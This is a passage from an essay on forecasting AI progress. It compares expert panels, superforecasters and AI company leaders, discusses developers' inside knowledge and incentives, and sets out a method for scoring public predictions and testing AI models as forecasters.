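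After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the format by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas a vote can be scored. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but the institute could also have asked how likely each scenario was. The correction also can't fix the data, because some respondents probably misread the question, and at least one has said he did.

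Another objection was that experts could choose only among the three scenarios. Even the slow one included robots that make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, so experts who expected less progress had no option that matched their view.

The broad contrast with the heads of AI companies holds despite these criticisms, because a later question produced a similar contrast. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

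The experts' forecasts imply that AGI reaches an even chance somewhat later than 2050. They named a date on the assumption that the panel would agree before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the median expert put 25% on a date by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 20%, 40% and 60%, so the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because it treats the medians as if one person had given them all.

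Some of the gap between 2057 and the companies' dates comes from the panel's definition of AGI, which excludes unreleased models and any model that outperforms every profession but at six times the cost. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before AI had solved either Millennium problem.

Independent forecasters also seem to change their minds too slowly. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Large surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. Forecasters who use their evidence well should move their dates later about as often as they move them earlier, because they would already have allowed for any change they could foresee. A shift of 37 years in one direction suggests that Metaculus users kept underestimating progress, though nobody can check these dates yet. LEAP's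 experts have moved less. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average forecast of AI's importance by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology like electricity.

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compares a developer's staff with the public. In August polls, 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly in how fast they expected it to improve. The percentages measure how many people expected this capability, not how likely they thought it was. If every employee thought the chance was 60%, all of them might say they expected it.

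Three months after the polls, an Anthropic mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is arguably as important as a Nobel-winning discovery, so it supports the staff's forecast. But people who doubt that AI will achieve much are unlikely to apply for a job at Anthropic, so the poll doesn't show how much employees' answers reflect what they learned inside the company rather than what they believed when they joined.

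### Inside knowledge and incentives

The best reason to trust developers is that they have seen models and data that outsiders have not. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies own the most informative data on how far AI is speeding up AI research, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes. Access to Anthropic's internal models did give METR new information, but it raised METR's estimate of the speed-up only modestly, from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

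In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu scored old predictions about technology and found more support for insiders. Futurists from an independent list all did badly. Luu says Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft foresaw the importance of various technologies with "uncanny accuracy", and half the predictions of Steve Yegge, an engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google, came true. Luu credits their deep knowledge of the field and how much information reached them through their companies. But he picked the successful forecasters from memory, and insiders who were right are easier to remember than those who were wrong.

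LEAP offers a less selective test. Its industry respondents gave much the same answers as its professors and policy specialists, which suggests that working in the industry gives people little special insight or bias. Of 408 comparisons between different kinds of expert, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so most had probably not seen the best unreleased models.

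Developers also control the money and computers that can make a forecast come true. OpenAI went from about 100 copies of its model to as many as 10,000 when it wanted to solve a Millennium problem. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat investment as a kind of forecast. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025. By comparison, Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade.

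Spending on this scale shows that the companies are serious, but not that they think success is likely. A company that would gain $2 trillion from being first to build AGI could justify spending $100 billion on any chance above 5%. It might also spend the money mainly because it feared a rival would get there first. Forecasts can also depend on things money can't buy, such as the permits Tesla lacked.

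The first reason to trust developers less is their incentives, which are easy to document. Microsoft announced its medical forecast while it was recruiting researchers from rival companies. In a submission to the US government about AI policy, Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Showing that such incentives change developers' predictions is harder, because people who sincerely expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to found AI companies, and they might make the same predictions even if they had nothing to sell.

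There is better evidence that developers influence the measurements other people use to make forecasts. Sarma and colleagues give two examples. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Meta entered a public chatbot ranking with a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed substantially from the model it released. Outside testers also often get much lower scores than developers report. Independent forecasters who extrapolate from developers' scores are therefore still influenced by the developers.

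Developers can also have an incentive to make modest claims. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a smaller speed-up than the private version suggested, and a higher figure would have crossed a threshold in the company's safety policy. Readers who automatically discounted the public figure because it came from a developer would have made their estimate less accurate.

Vague wording is a stronger reason for distrust, because anyone can check the wording. Hinton has given several accounts of his forecast, and Hassabis said he had misspoken, but only after a deadline had passed. OpenAI judged its "research intern" by a definition that included no success rate.

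People outside the companies have incentives too. Traders on prediction markets may own shares in AI companies and want to influence opinion, and commentators can gain an audience by being certain. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), reviewed predictions by Zitron, a widely cited AI sceptic. Zitron called Meta a dying company in November 2024, but its revenue grew by 22% both that year and the next. He also said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million.

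### How to score a public prediction

To score a public prediction fairly, the scorer first records its exact words, date and deadline, and decides what would count as success before looking at the outcome. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), which began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of why that attempt failed, concludes that a forecast date is meaningful only if people can check the target, they can compare one measurement with the next, and the stated uncertainty allows for changes in the test itself. If the words have two reasonable meanings, the scorer should publish a result for each. For example, Amodei's forecast about code was roughly right for his own company but wrong for the world as a whole, and a single verdict would hide one of these results.

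The next step is to collect the person's other predictions, because admirers and critics both quote selectively. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who became a director of engineering at Google, has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. He counted 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Luu checked the list behind the claim and put the accuracy at 7%. *Assessing Kurzweil*, a more favorable review, argues that even a true rate of 30% would be much better than chance, and calls him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

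Two people who read the same list and arrive at 86% and 7% must be using very different standards. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to Luu, also judges track records quite differently from him. Using several independent judges makes the result depend less on one person's strictness. Open Philanthropy describes how Richard Albright had eight experts separately rate 100 technology forecasts from the book *The Year 2000* on a five-point scale. Even then, some predictions may be impossible to decide, as slightly more than 10% were in *Assessing Kurzweil*.

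If a review counts every prediction, easy ones can hide the failures. If a commentator makes ten bold predictions at 99% confidence and all of them fail, the average Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), is 0.98. Adding 990 safe predictions at 99.99% that all come true lowers the average to about 0.01. To review Zitron's predictions, Luu asked ChatGPT to list them without favouring right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the original posts. He left out predictions that nobody could test and those that were almost bound to come true, such as the prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which is true of nearly any company that loses money.

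A percentage of correct predictions has the same weakness. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% in Luu's 2022 review, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. Arb Research, which has a higher opinion of futurists than Luu does, found similar hit rates for the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, but Clarke's correct predictions were arguably less impressive.

A scorer also needs to know what other people expected. The ideal comparison is an independent forecast of the same event, with the same deadline, made within a few weeks of the developer's. LEAP's forecast about the Millennium problems is less suitable because it came months later and depended partly on the prize rules. If no independent forecast exists, the scorer can use a baseline such as the existing trend.

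Forecasts of human-level AI tend to cluster around two decades ahead, so one possible baseline is to always answer "in 20 years". An expert who can't outperform that baseline has added nothing. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analyzed 95 such predictions and found that experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

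The last step is to calculate a score. A forecast with a probability gets a Brier score. The scorer has to guess what probability a phrase such as "completely obvious" stands for, so it is better to show the score for several guesses. If the forecaster gave only a date and the event has happened, the scorer can also compare the predicted wait with the actual one. Hassabis predicted a wait of at most 18 months and the solution took about 20, so he was off by a factor of 1.1. The LEAP panel's forecasts gave an even chance of a solution by about 2038, more than 12 years ahead, and the solution came after one year, so the panel was off by a factor of about 12. The prize rules explain some of this error, but probably not much. Hinton's five-year forecast is already off by a factor of at least two, and the factor will grow until AI reads every kind of scan better than radiologists do.

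The last step is to report how few cases there are. If three of a developer's five forecasts come true, the 95% confidence interval for their underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 95%, which rules out very little. Comparing two forecasters takes even more questions. If their Brier scores differ by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, about 280 questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. LEAP will include roughly 200 questions over three years, and many of them will stay open long after that. Hassabis has two forecasts to count, one about the Millennium problems and one about Isomorphic's first clinical trials.

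Developers could make the comparison much easier by answering LEAP's questions, with probabilities, when the panel does. Both sides would then forecast the same events with the same deadlines, and nobody would have to interpret an interview.

### AI models as independent forecasters

In principle, an AI model could supply an independent forecast within minutes of a developer's announcement, faster than any expert panel could. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. No model was right more than 53% of the time about whether an advance would happen by a given date, for events after its training data ended. Answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. The models were much better at choosing which of four methods would produce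 an advance. GPT-5.4 picked the right one 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The models also tended to predict advances too late, with a median error of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 13 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test's design exaggerates this tendency, which resembles human forecasters' caution about AI. The date questions covered only advances that had happened by March 2026, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also look too late on such a set because it leaves out advances that took longer. The six models are also well behind the best available in December 2026.

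Live contests are a better test of AI forecasters than questions about past events, because the answers to those questions can leak into the test through training data or web searches. Most claims that AI has caught up with human forecasters rely on such questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus has compared its best human forecasters with AI systems in four quarterly tournaments, and the humans won each by a large margin. They were still ahead of every individual system in May 2026, though the systems were steadily improving.

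In early 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP forecasts of when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that "bullish" is the wrong word for the superforecasters' answers. Good Judgment recruits superforecasters and argues for combining them with AI, so it too has a stake in when AI will overtake them.

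A more accurate model would still not be fully independent. A developer would have trained it, partly on text that repeats developers' predictions, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. Averaging forecasts from ten models would therefore reduce error less than averaging forecasts from ten people who had reached their views separately.

AI may be more useful for scoring predictions. Luu used ChatGPT to collect Zitron's predictions, but he disagreed with some of its interpretations of the posts and corrected them. He also asked ChatGPT and Claude to check his finished review. Both found minor errors, but ChatGPT also flagged several correct statements as errors. He writes that such checks had been nearly useless a year earlier.
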